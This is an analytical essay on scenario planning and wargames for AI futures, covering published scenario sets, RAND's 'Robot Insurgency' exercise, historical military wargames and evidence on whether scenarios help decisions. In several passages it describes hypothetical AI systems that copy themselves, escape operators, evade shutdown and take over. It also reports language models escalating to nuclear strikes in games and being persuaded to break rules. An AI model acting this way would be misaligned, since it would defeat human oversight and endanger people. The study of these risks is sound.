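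The danger of backcasting is that an author who knows the ending can nearly always find some route to it. The method can show that a takeover or a safe outcome is reachable, but not how many other routes lead to different outcomes. A two-axis grid has a modest advantage because the author must also fill in the other three boxes.

### Four published sets

Four recent scenario sets about AI show how much the builders' choices matter.

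The Government Office for Science built the first version of its scenarios, in 2023, from five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 32 combinations. A consistency check cut these to 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 version has six uncertainties: capability, access to AI, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation. It also has five scenarios, each scored from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty.

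*The future of AI*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), contains five scenarios, each with two endings. CFG presents them using two questions, whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor or many control it, but it built them from more. It began with 25 parameters and kept nine, each with a yes-or-no answer, which gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations. CFG published four rules for discarding some of these. Applied together, the rules leave 210, so CFG got from there to about ten stories mainly by judging which combinations were similar. It then changed the stories in response to outside experts. For example, CFG had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but reviewers suggested a long standoff, so it wrote both endings.

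In *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe a set that the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, prepared for a workshop with the Canadian government. They chose five scenarios from the 30 possible combinations of five rates of progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers. They favoured extreme cases because governments tend to neglect them. Although they consider it very unlikely that people could control a superintelligence, they included two scenarios in which this happens because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

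*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) builds its four scenarios around what governments do. In "Off Switch and Halt", countries develop the means to stop dangerous AI work everywhere and eventually use them. In "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI and control it worldwide. In "Light-Touch", governments continue today's limited regulation. In "Threat of Sabotage", countries hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to damage them.

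| Set | Uncertainties | Stories | Treatment of policy | Does takeover appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science | Six | Five | Assumes no British response | Nearly, in "Take-Off" |
| CFG | Nine, presented as two | Five, with two endings each | A treaty and US–China rivalry are among the nine | Yes, in an ending called "Loss of Control" |
| CIGI | Three | Five | Suggests responses after each story | Yes, in "Rogue ASI" |
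| Barnett and Scher | One, the response of governments | Four | Policy defines the scenarios | As a risk within each scenario |

"Take-Off" stops slightly short of a takeover, since it leaves open whether people could still regain control. In CIGI's "Rogue ASI" (artificial superintelligence), it is probably too late to regain control once the system can outthink humanity. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extinction from AI, do not write a separate takeover scenario. They rate the risk of losing control as low under a halt, medium under threats of sabotage, and high in the other two scenarios.

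How a set of scenarios treats policy depends on who will use it. The Government Office for Science leaves out any British response so that officials can add a policy and see what difference it makes. If the stories already contained a good policy, its benefits would be hard to separate from everything else. But other countries act in the stories, so Britain looks oddly passive, and an outsider could easily mistake the results for a forecast of Britain's future. Barnett and Scher write for people in American national security, for whom a national AI project is a real option, so it makes sense to vary the policy from one scenario to the next.

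### What the choice of axes leaves out

Barnett and Scher's axis leaves out the difficulty of alignment. They regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon, and they assume this in all four scenarios. None of the scenarios shows a future in which alignment is fairly easy, although that would change the risk ratings a great deal. CIGI treats human control as a separate uncertainty, so its scenarios can include both keeping control and losing it.

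A different gap in the Government Office for Science's scenarios is that none combines very capable AI with slow adoption. The Office generally assumes that more capable AI will be adopted more widely, though it acknowledges that law, culture or limited access could keep adoption low. Of the five scenarios, the two with the least capable AI have the lowest adoption scores, and the other three all score 4 or 5. The missing combination is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's normal-technology view, so officials who used only this set would not test their plans against one of the main alternatives to a takeover.

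Builders also disagree about which factors should count as separate uncertainties. CFG dropped job losses because they depend largely on how independently AI can work, and dropped public backlash because it matters mainly by making a treaty or a slowdown more likely. This sensibly avoids counting the same thing twice. After reviewers commented on its first set, the Government Office for Science instead made job losses a separate uncertainty, because how widely people use AI and what it does to their jobs are different questions. Job losses may well be the most important uncertainty for an employment ministry.

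Some omissions directly affect takeover stories. One of CFG's rules discards worlds in which AI has not greatly accelerated AI research and alignment remains unsolved, on the grounds that misalignment is less pressing when systems are weaker. CIGI likewise focuses on controllable AI when progress is slow. CFG's rule leaves little room for stories like the Government Office's "Open Frontier" scenario, in which progress slows but AI systems still escape their operators, gather resources and evade shutdown.

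CFG also left out worlds where powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy, not because it considered these worlds unlikely. Judging by CFG's own definitions, though, the rule as printed discards the opposite case. Such a mistake matters because each rule about two yes-or-no parameters removes a quarter of all combinations.

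Builders choose scenarios for relevance as well as plausibility, so the number of scenarios depicting a given kind of future does not indicate how likely it is. Three of CIGI's five scenarios involve superintelligence by 2030, which reflects a decision to study neglected dangers, not a 60 per cent probability.

### Is there a business-as-usual scenario?

CFG argues that even today's AI will change work and culture as more people adopt it, so "there is no business-as-usual scenario" to include in a set. By contrast, planners since Kahn have usually included a surprise-free scenario.

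Much of the conflict comes from the phrase "business as usual", which has several meanings. CFG uses it to mean that society carries on without much disruption. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses it to mean that governments and organisations take no new measures against AI risks, however much disruption follows. A surprise-free scenario differs from both because it follows the trends that decision makers expect to continue, and these can be dramatic. The Government Office for Science cites measurements by the research group METR of the longest software tasks that leading AI systems complete about half the time. The length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase in 23 months. For a decision maker who expects that pace to continue, the surprise-free scenario is that the length reaches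 2,160 hours, more than a year of full-time work, after another 23 months.

CFG's view has some support as a claim about society. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think that the world would still go through an unprecedented transformation if AI stopped improving in 2026, because businesses have barely begun to use the AI that already exists. They compare this to electricity, which also took time to spread, though they expect AI to spread faster.

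Still, "A bright winter", one of the endings to CFG's own "Plateau" scenario, is fairly close to business as usual. A huge attempt to train a better AI system brings only modest gains, and technology shares fall. Most people have time to adapt, and by 2029 many see AI as "just another tool in society's toolkit". The Government Office's "Slow Burn" is similar, with little extra economic growth and few job losses outside certain occupations. Both scenarios involve some change, but of a kind that would be familiar to an official who expects AI to turn out like the internet.

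Such a scenario belongs in the set because of that official, just as Wack included his three-miracles scenario because of Shell's managers. Barnett and Scher treat "Light-Touch", the scenario closest to the present, in a similar way. They describe its advantages, such as quick economic benefits, and then argue that it cannot last, because governments will step in once AI becomes important to their armies and economies. A reader who expects today's arrangements to continue can see which part of that argument to dispute.

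## What does a wargame show that a written story cannot?

A writer decides what everyone in a written scenario does, and can make a government delay for a month to suit the plot. In a wargame, people play opposing roles and each decision changes the situation the others face, so the designer who sets up the crisis can't be sure how it will end.

### How a game runs

Suppose an AI company wants to rehearse for the day its engineers find that a model has copied itself to outside computers. The organisers appoint an umpire and form three teams to play the company, the government and the AI system. Each team reads a private briefing. The company's team learns that six hours of its records are missing, the government's team learns that a foreign spy agency has noticed something odd, and only the AI's team learns where the copies are.

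Each team writes down its move and passes it to the umpire. Suppose the company wipes the affected machines and tells nobody, while the government, acting on a rumour, sends investigators to examine them. The umpire decides how the two moves interact, which is called adjudication, and tells each team only what it could have observed. The investigators find blank machines and conclude that the company is covering something up, which neither team wanted. A single author could have invented this outcome, but only by keeping track of both sides' secrets and writing each side's move as if they didn't know the other's.

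After a few turns, the players drop their roles and discuss what they were trying to do and why they misread one another. This discussion is often more useful than the ending. In *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, Cohen (2026) writes that good designers investigate processes more than results, and that a game's endpoint may mean less than the play that led to it.

A tabletop exercise is a looser kind of game in which players say what they would do as an imagined crisis unfolds. Often all the players are on the same side, and nobody plays an opponent. Many games about advanced AI are tabletop exercises, which limits what anyone can learn from them.

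### Rules or an umpire's judgement

*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes "rigid" games, in which rules determine what happens, from "free play", in which players can try anything and somebody judges the result. Prussian officers developed both in the nineteenth century, starting with rigid games that used dice and casualty tables. Some later found these so slow that they let an experienced officer decide the results instead.

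Suppose the government in the example orders cloud companies to delete the copies. In a rigid game, a table might give the order a 50 per cent chance of success, and the umpire would roll a die. In free play, the umpire would ask how the companies could recognise the copies, hear how the players controlling the AI had disguised them, and make a ruling.

The same rules apply to every team, and another group can replay the game and compare results. But rules only cover moves the designer foresaw. War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, adds that rigid teaching games can become detached from reality, and that learning the rules can distract players from the lesson.

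An umpire's judgement avoids those problems but gives one person a lot of power. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) draws on the wargaming specialist Stephen Downes-Martin, who regards umpires as dominant players rather than impartial judges. This matters a great deal for AI takeover, because the umpire has to rule on the questions that divide the experts. An umpire who agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares would probably rule that the copies survive, while one who holds the normal-technology view might rule that the companies find them by the afternoon. The same moves would then lead to opposite endings, and neither ending would be evidence about who was right.

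### The moves nobody thought of

Thomas Schelling, an economist who ran crisis games for American officials in the early 1960s, gave the best-known argument for playing against another person. He pointed out that no analyst, however rigorous or imaginative, can list the things that would never occur to them.

This is true by definition, but it has practical consequences. An analyst who checks a plan for missing moves searches with the same habits of mind that left them out, so another week of work mostly produces more ideas of the familiar sort. A colleague who comments on the plan has different blind spots but tends to accept the way it frames the problem. An opponent who wants to win will look for whatever the plan has neglected and has no reason to mention it beforehand. Wack's team at Shell did some of this on paper when they asked what they would want if they were Iranian, but Iran's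 answers still came from planners in London.

The opponent has blind spots too, so a game can lengthen the list of possible moves but never complete it.

### Sigma II-64

In September 1964, the wargaming staff of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff ran a game called Sigma II-64 at the Pentagon. They wanted to test whether gradually heavier bombing would persuade North Vietnam to stop supporting the insurgency in the South. The players included McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, and General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force. A Blue team played the United States, a Red team played North Vietnam and its allies, and a control group decided the results of their moves.

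As Blue increased the pressure, Red sent more forces south instead of giving in. The bombing achieved little because North Vietnam was a farming country and the guerrillas needed few supplies from outside. Blue was drawn towards a large ground war. The historian H. R. McMaster, in *Dereliction of Duty* (1997), treats the game as a clear warning about the strategy the administration was about to adopt.

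In February 1965, Bundy recommended sustained bombing, which began the following month. By 1969 the United States had more than half a million troops in Vietnam. Playing the game had evidently not changed Bundy's mind enough to alter his recommendation, much as most of Shell's managers listened to Wack's 1972 scenarios and carried on as before. Unlike Bundy and McMaster, LeMay concluded that bombing would work if it was heavy from the start.

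Officials had some reason to discount the result, because the Americans who played Red were guessing how much punishment the North Vietnamese would accept. They guessed well, but nobody could have been sure of that in 1964. Sigma II-64 is also remembered because it resembled what followed, and a game whose ending never came true is unlikely to become famous.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

Millennium Challenge 2002 was a far larger exercise that combined computer simulation with real troops. The US Joint Forces Command spent about $250 million on it, and about 13,500 people took part. It was meant to test new ways of fighting that relied on superior information and fast communications. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the Red side, which represented a hostile state in the Persian Gulf.

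Blue expected to listen in on Red's communications. Van Riper sent orders by motorcycle courier instead, and when Blue issued an ultimatum, he attacked first, with a salvo of missiles and a swarm of small boats. Within minutes, the simulation recorded the loss of more than a dozen American ships, including an aircraft carrier. Van Riper's tactics illustrate Schelling's point well, because the planners knew about motorcycles and small boats but had not thought an enemy would use them this way.

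The controllers brought the ships back and restarted the game. They then told Red to switch on radars so that Blue could destroy them, and forbade it to fire on some of the aircraft bringing in troops. Van Riper gave up his command in protest. Joint Forces Command announced that the exercise had supported its new ideas, but conceded in its final report that the controllers had eventually constrained Red so much that the ending was scripted.

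The controllers had good reasons to restart the game. Thousands of troops were waiting to practise a landing, which they could not do with the fleet sunk, and the command argued that the simulation had placed the ships unrealistically close to shore. But these reasons did not justify treating Blue's later victory as a test of anything. An organisation that pays for a game can overrule its result as well as ignore it, and so could an AI company that rehearses its own failures.

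### Games about advanced AI

In Intelligence Rising, typically four teams play governments, such as those of the United States and China, and technology companies competing to develop powerful AI. The game's facilitators described patterns from 43 games over four years. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), they found that the companies usually ended up in a race, and stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Governments that thought they were losing sometimes used military force to stop the leader. The facilitators also concluded that international cooperation was crucial to avoiding catastrophe.

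These findings come from people who helped create and run the game. Players cast as competitors in a race can be expected to race, so the gap between what companies told governments and what they did is more informative than the racing itself, which can happen without such a gap.

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit organisation behind AI 2027, runs its own tabletop exercise. More than 200 people have taken part, including experts and policymakers, according to SHRM, an American association for human resources managers. The project explains in a footnote to its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* that the exercise is useful partly because each participant follows the goals and incentives of an assigned role. The resulting stories are therefore roughly in equilibrium, meaning that no major actor is passing up an obviously better move. An author working alone can easily forget, for example,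 that a country which has signed a treaty may be looking for a way out of it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) drew on about 25 such exercises. The footnote gives no tally of how the games ended, so the exercise is better known for its ideas than its findings.

RAND, where Kahn wrote his first scenarios, has done the most to document its games. Its Infinite Potential exercises adapt RAND's older "The Day After" format, and each presents a group with an AI crisis in two turns. By October 2025, RAND's Girven had counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 people per two-hour session. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

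The exercise closest to a takeover story is "Robot Insurgency", which Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran four times starting in spring 2025 and describe in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. Players act as senior members of the National Security Council and advise the president. In the first turn, unknown attackers have struck cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the country, and 26 people have died in Los Angeles. In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents do not communicate, have spread through computer systems worldwide, and are taking over factories.

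In all four runs, players got stuck on who was responsible. If China had attacked, they wanted to get forces ready around Taiwan, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to quickly lock down networks and stop it spreading. Since they could hardly do both, they looked for actions that would make sense in either case, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications. In every run they also wanted to switch off the machines most at risk, but found that they didn't know which machines those were, who could give the order, or whether it would work on a compromised machine.

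A written story could include all this, but its readers would probably know from the first page that an AI was responsible. The players had to decide what to do about China before they knew that, and the consequences of a wrong guess became obvious in the second turn.

Smith and colleagues' evidence has limits. Current or former officials filled only 17 of the 50 places, 11 of them in a single session. Analysts filled nearly all the other places. The exercise also had no opposing team. Players discussed what they would do, then the facilitator presented the next part of a prepared crisis, so a clever decision in the first turn could not stop the AI agents from spreading. The exercise was good at exposing questions officials could not answer, but it did not test whether the measures they asked for would work.

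RAND's other games cover different dangers. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises, with 119 participants, about the accidental release of a virus that AI helped design. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) brings together 26 games about severe economic disruption. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown*, China develops AGI, and some participants play China while others play American agencies, so the game has the opponent that "Robot Insurgency" lacks.

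The October article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately gaming out how the public and politicians would react to an AI catastrophe. The executives thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI told Curi that its teams work through a range of possible situations and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

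Curi does not describe how these exercises run, so it is unclear whether anyone plays an opponent. The planning she reports is mainly about politics, including how to educate members of Congress before they write new laws. A company could rehearse that thoroughly and still not know who is allowed to switch off a model outside working hours.

### Why a game is not a sample of the future

Even if excellent players lose control of the AI in eight games out of ten, it does not follow that the chance of takeover is 80 per cent.

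People who sit down to an exercise about AGI expect something to go wrong with it, and will suspect it sooner than they would in ordinary life. Smith and colleagues say they chose to emphasise loss of control because the possible harm is so large, which is a sensible reason to study it but not evidence of how often it would happen. Players also want something to do. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, note that games give people a strong bias towards action that runs contrary to reality. A real president can wait for a fortnight, but few people who have set aside an afternoon for a game will choose to do nothing.

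The umpire or the designer decides what effect each action has. In a game about tanks, people can check the assumptions about range and fuel against real tanks, but nobody has comparable records of how a superintelligence behaves when someone tries to switch it off.

Even if four runs of a game were independent, an event with a 47 per cent chance of happening in each run would happen in all four about one time in twenty, since 0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05. Four hundred runs would give a much better estimate, but only of how often the event happens in that game, with that premise and those rules.

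When a game includes a superhuman AI, a human usually plays it. That person may think of moves the other players missed, but Schelling's argument applies here too, and with more force, because the moves that make a superintelligence dangerous are the ones no human would think of, including the one playing it. The umpire can compensate by ruling that the AI's plans succeed, but then the AI wins because the umpire decided it should. A human player might also make the AI too strong, by giving it a single purpose and perfect coordination that a real system might lack. RAND avoided the problem in "Robot Insurgency" by keeping the AI silent, but as a result nobody worked out what its goals were.

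A single run of a game can still expose a flaw in a plan. If a player finds a way around the plan that the planners can't counter, the flaw is real, however unlikely the rest of the story was.

### Language models as players and umpires

Language models could play the same crisis hundreds of times, which is impractical with human players. Armed forces are already trying this. *Are we ready for AI-powered wargaming?* (Wargaming Weekly, October 2026) reported a Marine Corps tournament that pitted humans against AI and the US Naval War College's first conference on the subject. Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shall We Play a Game?* that researchers should study the safety of such systems closely, because what happens in these games may influence real decisions.

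The results so far depend heavily on how researchers set up the game. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play rival leaders in nuclear crises, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the simulations. League and Dawson then ran a different game, in which two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute. The models avoided war but carried out some nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the models again avoided war and carried out no demonstrations. Finally, they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, rather than letting it choose its own aims, and the models used nuclear weapons.

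Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame escalation on the models' training data, which they think contain far more writing about coercion and deterrence than about backing down. League and Dawson suggest the game's objectives matter more than the model's character. They admit they can't tell which explanation is right, since they ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's in letting players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, and in setting them no goals at first.

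A change as small as the language of the instructions can also affect a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found this by varying only that language when it gave nine models the last round of a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons and launching them meant certain victory. An earlier experiment, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), compared 214 national security experts with teams simulated by language models. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they did. Those models are now very old, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model told to play a cautious president will act like one.

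Models also have trouble as umpires. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (2026) tested whether players could get a model to break the rules of a role-playing game by wording their requests persuasively. On average the models gave way in 8 to 10 per cent of cases, depending on the setting. Human umpires can be persuaded too, though the test did not measure how often. But one wrong ruling early in a crisis can change everything after it. League and Dawson also warn that models confidently invent facts, particularly in long sessions.

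Cohen doubts that language models will ever replace expert players in matrix games, in which players argue for what should happen next. Models don't hold grudges against the facilitator or forget things the way people do, and Cohen thinks these human weaknesses help a game resemble a real conflict. Cohen also mentions that OpenAI's models recently broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and asks how anyone could trust such models to follow the rules.

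These are good reasons not to let a model play the president. They are weaker reasons not to let it play the AI, because a tendency to break out of the game is close to what the organisers want to study. But a current model is not a superintelligence, and if Panda and Reddie are right about training data, it may act out the takeover stories it has read. Telling the AI's player to seize control is also much like telling Red, in League and Dawson's experiment, to settle the dispute on its own terms. A takeover that follows may result more from the briefing than from anything about AI. Organisers could check by running the same game with several different briefings, including one that gives the AI no goal.

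## Does scenario planning improve decisions?

The usual evidence that scenario planning improves decisions is the story of Shell and the 1973 oil crisis. This evidence is weak because Shell was one company, nobody knows how it would have fared without scenarios, and most of the details come from people who took part in the planning.

Advocates also point to Shell's results afterwards. Futures Garden's *Scenario Planning*, an online introduction to the method, repeats a common claim that Shell rose from seventh to second place among the major oil companies, but notes that scholars dispute whether scenarios caused this. One rival explanation is that governments took over many foreign oil concessions in the 1970s, so a company that depended less on them would have gained on its competitors regardless of how it planned.

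By 1981, 38 per cent of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, reported using scenario planning, according to *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014). Even if scenario planning had no effect, a few of those roughly 380 companies would have done extremely well, and people would have written about them.

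An experiment can avoid these problems by comparing people who use scenarios with similar people who don't, but researchers then have to decide what counts as a better decision. Results alone are a poor guide because a sensible decision can turn out badly, as when a family leaves an hour early for the airport and still misses the plane. Most experimenters have therefore measured something easier, such as how confident people feel or whether they change their minds.

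### Do scenarios make people less sure of themselves?

Planners often recommend scenarios to reduce overconfidence. A manager might say she is 90 per cent sure that next year's sales will fall between 100 and 120, even though the ranges she gives with that much confidence contain the true figure only half the time. If scenarios remind her of what could go wrong, she may give a wider range.

Paul Schoemaker, a management scholar, found this effect in 1993, in what are still the best-known experiments on the subject. He asked MBA students to forecast quantities such as profit margins and market share and to put a range around each forecast. They widened their ranges after using scenarios. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, found the opposite. They asked psychology undergraduates to forecast things like the murder rate in Chicago and the world's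 population over five decades. Students who read at least one scenario were more confident than a control group that read none.

Phadnis and colleagues suggest two reasons for the conflict. Schoemaker had no control group, so his students might have widened their ranges simply because they had thought about the question longer. His students also knew more about their subject than the undergraduates knew about theirs.

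Neither result shows that anyone's judgement improved. A range from zero to infinity would always contain the true figure, but it would be useless. To find out whether the wider ranges were better, a researcher would have to wait for the true figures and count how often they fell inside the ranges.

### Three workshops on freight

Phadnis and colleagues studied how scenarios affect people who make long-range decisions professionally. They ran day-long workshops for three American transport agencies that were planning investments in ports, railways and roads for the next 30 years. The participants included heads of haulage firms, transport executives and government planners, and the agencies intended to use their advice.

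A few days before the workshop, each expert judged every proposed investment and stated how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert to one of three or four scenarios, while balancing the types of employer in each group. The experts read their scenario, discussed it in a group for a morning, and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in that future. They then judged the investments again. In the afternoon, they heard from the other groups and judged the investments a final time.

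Average confidence hardly changed. At the second agency, an ocean port, it was 81.1 per cent before the workshop and 81.4 per cent after, even though 70 per cent of the individual judgements changed. Some experts became more confident and others less, and the changes roughly cancelled out.

The experts' advice on what to build for the next 30 years depended partly on which scenario the researchers had given them. After the morning session at the port, experts had changed 62 judgements about investments that their group considered useful in its scenario, and 63 per cent of those changes favoured the investment. Of the 70 changed judgements about investments the group considered wasteful, 69 per cent went against the investment.

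The most confident experts changed their judgements least often. At the port, those who had been certain of a judgement changed it 37 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for all judgements. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because a person who is already certain cannot become more certain. But it still counts against a method that planners value mainly for unsettling fixed views.

There was no control group here either, because the agencies needed everyone's advice, so we don't know how many experts would have changed their answers if the researchers had just asked them again a few days later. The group votes also came from the same people whose individual opinions the researchers were tracking, so a persuasive speaker in the morning discussion could have shifted both the votes and the opinions.

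At the third agency, 27 experts chose how firmly to commit to each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. Their four strategies ranged from building specific projects (the least flexible) to setting money aside for later (the most flexible). After they had worked with several scenarios, support for the least flexible strategy fell from 65 to 50 per cent, and support for the second most flexible rose from 12 to 23 per cent.

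This is probably the most encouraging result in the study, since flexibility is valuable when the future is uncertain. But it can also delay necessary work. American roads were in poor condition, and the experts may have been right to want some projects started whatever happened. The questionnaire also stated how flexible each strategy was, so after a day spent on uncertainty the experts could easily have guessed which answer the organisers would welcome.

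### Better decisions, or only different ones?

Meissner and Wulf (2013) tested whether scenario planning reduces framing bias, an outcome closer to decision quality. They randomly assigned graduate management students to a full scenario exercise, part of one, or none. Framing bias is the tendency to choose differently depending on how the same facts are worded. For example, people may approve a project when told it has an 80 per cent chance of success but reject it when told it has a 20 per cent chance of failure. Scenarios reduced the bias, and the students who used them also rated their own decisions more highly.

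Less framing bias is a real but limited improvement. The wording of a choice should not affect the decision, but a person who ignores the wording can still be consistently wrong. The students' ratings of their own decisions are much weaker evidence, because people who have just worked through a long exercise tend to feel that they decided carefully.

*The Effects of Scenarios on Decision-Making Quality in Early Design* (Parolin, McAloone and Pigosso, 2023) also relied on people's own ratings. Eleven employees of a manufacturing company and 36 engineering students had ten minutes to choose between two product designs, using a report on costs and environmental impact. Everyone then chose between two more designs. This time, 28 of them also saw how each design would do in two future scenarios, while the other 19 got only the ordinary report. After each choice, participants rated their decision-making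 on statements such as "I considered uncertainty and unknowns in my decision-making approach".

The scenario group's ratings changed more favourably than the control group's on six of seven decision practices. These six differences were small, ranging from 0.05 of a point on a scale from 0 to 4, for taking a structured approach, to 0.46, for considering uncertainty. On three of the six practices, the scenario group did not improve and came out ahead only because the control group's ratings fell further. None of the seven differences was statistically significant. If scenarios had no effect and each difference were a separate coin toss, six or more would still favour scenarios about one time in sixteen. The differences are not independent, because the same people rated all seven practices on the same form, so the result is even weaker evidence than that calculation suggests.

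Parolin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that scenarios tend to produce higher-quality decisions. Their data are equally compatible with a modest benefit and with no benefit. They also could not check whether anyone had picked the better design, because each pair of designs involved a trade-off between money and the environment.

The largest effects in this literature are harder to interpret. Bodin, Chermack and Coons surveyed 170 people at ten organisations before and after a series of scenario workshops, along with 44 people who attended none (*The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, 2016). The survey scored five decision-making styles, each from 1 to 5. The effect size, d, is the change divided by the typical spread of the scores, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

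| Style | Before | After | Effect size (d) | Change in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 3.78 | 2.71 | 1.31 | −0.01 |
| Intuitive | 2.91 | 4.02 | 1.51 | −0.02 |
| Dependent (seeks advice) | 2.85 | 3.57 | 1.03 | +0.07 |
| Avoidant (puts decisions off) | 2.36 | 1.67 | 0.73 | +0.46 |
| Spontaneous (snap decisions) | 2.54 | 1.85 | 0.73 | −0.07 |

Bodin and colleagues welcome the shift towards intuition. They suggest that working through several futures is like creating memories of them, which makes people better at piecing together what they see. But after the workshops, people agreed far less with the statements on the rational scale, such as "I make decisions in a logical and systematic way". That would be an alarming result for a course that trained surgeons or pilots.

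Habits are unlikely to have changed this much in a few workshops. Participants may instead have reported the attitude the workshops encouraged. The study did not assign them to groups at random, and the groups differed from the start, with the comparison group scoring only 2.97 on the rational scale. Even if the shift was real, its value would depend on the decision. Intuition works well for people who have seen many similar cases, but nobody has that experience with AI takeover.

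Two other experiments judged the decisions themselves against a standard. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery, using a tool that presented either scenarios or forecasts. Those who saw scenarios were more likely to choose strategies that performed well across the whole range of possible futures, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst ones. This is the best experimental support for scenario planning. The comparison with forecasts is the one that matters in practice, because a company that gives up scenarios will probably use forecasts instead.

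The other experiment found the opposite. Participants set production levels for a product, a task with a known best answer, and those who also received best-case and worst-case scenarios chose levels further from it. They tended to focus on whichever scenario matched the latest sales figure and discount the other. Scenario planning isn't meant for routine tasks with plenty of data, such as production planning, but the result shows that people given two contrasting scenarios won't necessarily weigh both.

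### Evidence from companies and governments

Very few researchers have checked whether organisations that use scenarios do better. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) studied British water companies and information technology consultancies and found that those using scenarios tended to have higher profits and returns on capital. But this could be because profitable companies can more easily spare people to write scenarios.

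The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) reviewed 52 works that evaluate scenarios, and their study was the only one of organisational performance it found. The review found "little compelling evidence to support the significant claims often made" for scenarios. It found no follow-up study of whether scenarios had led organisations to more robust strategies, meaning ones that do fairly well in many different futures. The RAND researchers who carried out the review were not hostile outsiders, since one of them, Robert Lempert, develops scenario methods himself.

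The review also raises doubts about whether scenarios prepare people for surprises. In 1999, a commission on American national security looked at 20 earlier scenario studies and found that all of them tended to extrapolate from the worries of their day. In another comparison of 22 scenario exercises, none of those that relied on computer models included a surprise. The usual two-axis method may even remove surprises, because planners discard combinations that look inconsistent to them.

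Newer work has added little to the evidence. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of articles on the method and refers to its "proven advantages". It cites Schoemaker's 1993 experiments and a 2023 review of reviews by Cordova-Pozo and Rouwette in *Futures*. A review of reviews can be no stronger than the original studies, which are few and mostly small. Schoemaker, who co-wrote the 2026 paper, had called the evidence for scenario planning "anecdotal" in 2004.

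The articles are less favorable to scenario planning than the introduction. One examined public reports from 24 large Australian companies that use scenarios to assess climate risk, and found that many treated the work as a box-ticking exercise. Most gave little detail on how they built the scenarios or how the results affected their strategy.

Another article describes NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a planning team wrote three scenarios after a new director asked for a 20-year strategy in 2005. In one, the centre worked with commercial and foreign partners. Many of the centre's leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own. The centre later formed such partnerships anyway, and the article credits the discussions the scenarios started. This may be right, but the account has the same problem as the Shell case,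 since one of its two authors had spent more than three decades at NASA and the growth of private spaceflight would have pushed the centre towards partnerships in any case.

*The Scenario Quality Assessment Method* (Curnin, Brooks and Brooks, 2025) offers criteria for judging the quality of crisis scenarios and tests whether different raters give the same scenario similar marks. The method is useful for comparing scenarios, but agreement between raters does not show that a scenario helps anyone.

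### Should there be more experiments?

In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023) argue that the field has relied for too long on case studies, particularly of Shell. Case studies can show how a change unfolds, but experiments are better at showing whether a particular part of the method causes it.

Many scholars object to testing scenario planning in laboratory experiments. They argue that any benefit comes from the whole process, including the arguments between colleagues and the history of the company, so an experiment that isolates one step leaves out most of what matters. Derbyshire and colleagues respond with a comparison to medicine. An illness may have both social and biological causes, and a patient may do best with two treatments together, but doctors still test each treatment separately and then test the combination.

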